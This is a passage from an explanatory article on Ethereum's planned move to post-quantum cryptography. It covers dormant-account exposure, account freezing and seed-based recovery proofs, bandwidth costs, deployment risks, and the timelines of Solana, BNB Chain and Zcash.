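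Moving the consensus layer's records from SHA-256 to Keccak is a smaller job for the clients. Rebuilding the tree of validator records takes roughly eight million hashes, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. The contracts and bridges that still expect SHA-256 are the difficult part. The September plan predates the recommendation and does not include this change. Developers can reasonably leave it until after they replace the signatures, because replacing the elliptic curves is more urgent.

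### Accounts that never move

Some owners have died, lost their keys or forgotten that they hold any ether. Nobody can migrate these accounts for them, and a thief able to derive their private keys could take the ether. The Foundation's post-quantum team puts this exposure at around 0.1% of Ethereum's supply, or about 120,000 ETH, worth nearly $190 million at early December's price. Its estimate for Bitcoin is roughly 5% of supply.

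Gershteyn and Alber estimate that 50 to 65% of all ether is in accounts with visible public keys, so the true loss could be much larger. The 0.1% figure is realistic only if nearly every living owner migrates in time.

The community could leave the remaining accounts alone or freeze them. Freezing would protect the coins from thieves, but it would also lock out any owner who returned after a long absence, and it would set a precedent for interfering with people's property. The Foundation's team says that doing nothing is more viable for Ethereum than for Bitcoin because the accounts hold relatively few coins.

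Buterin described another possibility in 2024. Most wallets derive their private keys by hashing a secret seed, usually written down as a list of words. After an emergency freeze, an owner could use a STARK to prove that they knew the seed without revealing it. A thief who had worked out the private key from the public key, but didn't know the seed, could not produce that proof. This would rescue many inattentive owners, but not those who lost their words or whose software picked a key at random without a seed.

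Migration can also cause losses. Some users will write down the wrong recovery words, send their funds to a fake migration site or discard an old key while a contract still requires it. Unlike an emergency migration, a long, voluntary one gives wallet developers time to fix confusing designs before most people use them.

### More data and rushed code

Hash-based votes will use more of validators' bandwidth, even though a SNARK eventually replaces the separate signatures. At 2,536 bytes per signature, each of today's 64 subnetworks would carry about 1.1 megabytes of signatures per slot, compared with 42 kilobytes for BLS, and computers often receive the same vote from several neighbours. Most home connections could handle this, but those with slow uploads might not. Basis Desk reports that developers plan to examine hardware limits to protect people who stake from home.

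The Foundation's post-quantum team warned in early 2026 that "rushed deployment of immature cryptography can introduce more risk than it removes". The new schedule increases that risk because the Foundation expects work on several upgrades to overlap, so the same people may be fixing one while they specify the next. Dropping FOCIL helps because it frees consensus developers and removes the need to test how FOCIL and Frames affect each other.

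In response, the Foundation has assigned its protocol security team, which recently doubled in size, to oversee the upgrade. More reviewers will help most if they join before the designs are final, because a flaw found after validators have registered their keys could require every key to be registered again.

The Foundation is also relying on formal verification, which a team led by Alex Hicks is applying to the SNARK components that will combine signatures. But programmers have to update a formal proof when they change the code it describes, and the switch from Poseidon to Keccak has just changed a central part of that code. A schedule that leaves no time to update the proofs would undermine the Foundation's main protection against bugs.

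### Solana, Zcash and BNB Chain

Other blockchains have announced earlier dates. Baird reports that Solana aims for post-quantum asset security in March 2027, BNB Chain wants to begin deployment on a test network in January, and Zcash's developers hope to release quantum-resistant signatures in December 2026.

These dates describe smaller steps than the Foundation's 2029 deadline, so they do not show that Ethereum is two or three years behind. Solana's target is for protecting assets, while the Foundation's deadline also covers validators' votes and blobs. Solana also has more reason to protect accounts quickly, because an ordinary Solana address is itself a public key, exposed before its owner has signed anything. Since January 2025, Solana users have had an optional hash-based vault, which uses each Winternitz key once and then moves the remaining funds to a new one.

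BNB Chain's January date is for a test network, with no real money at stake. BNB Chain's accounts use the same kind of ECDSA signature as Ethereum's, but it has only a few dozen validators. If forty validators each sent a 3,000-byte signature separately, the total would be just 120 kilobytes, so BNB Chain could manage without anything like leanVM.

Zcash's private transactions include payment details encrypted with elliptic-curve methods, and anyone can store these details now in the hope of reading them later. New signatures released in December could protect the coins from theft, but they would not restore the secrecy of payments already on the blockchain.
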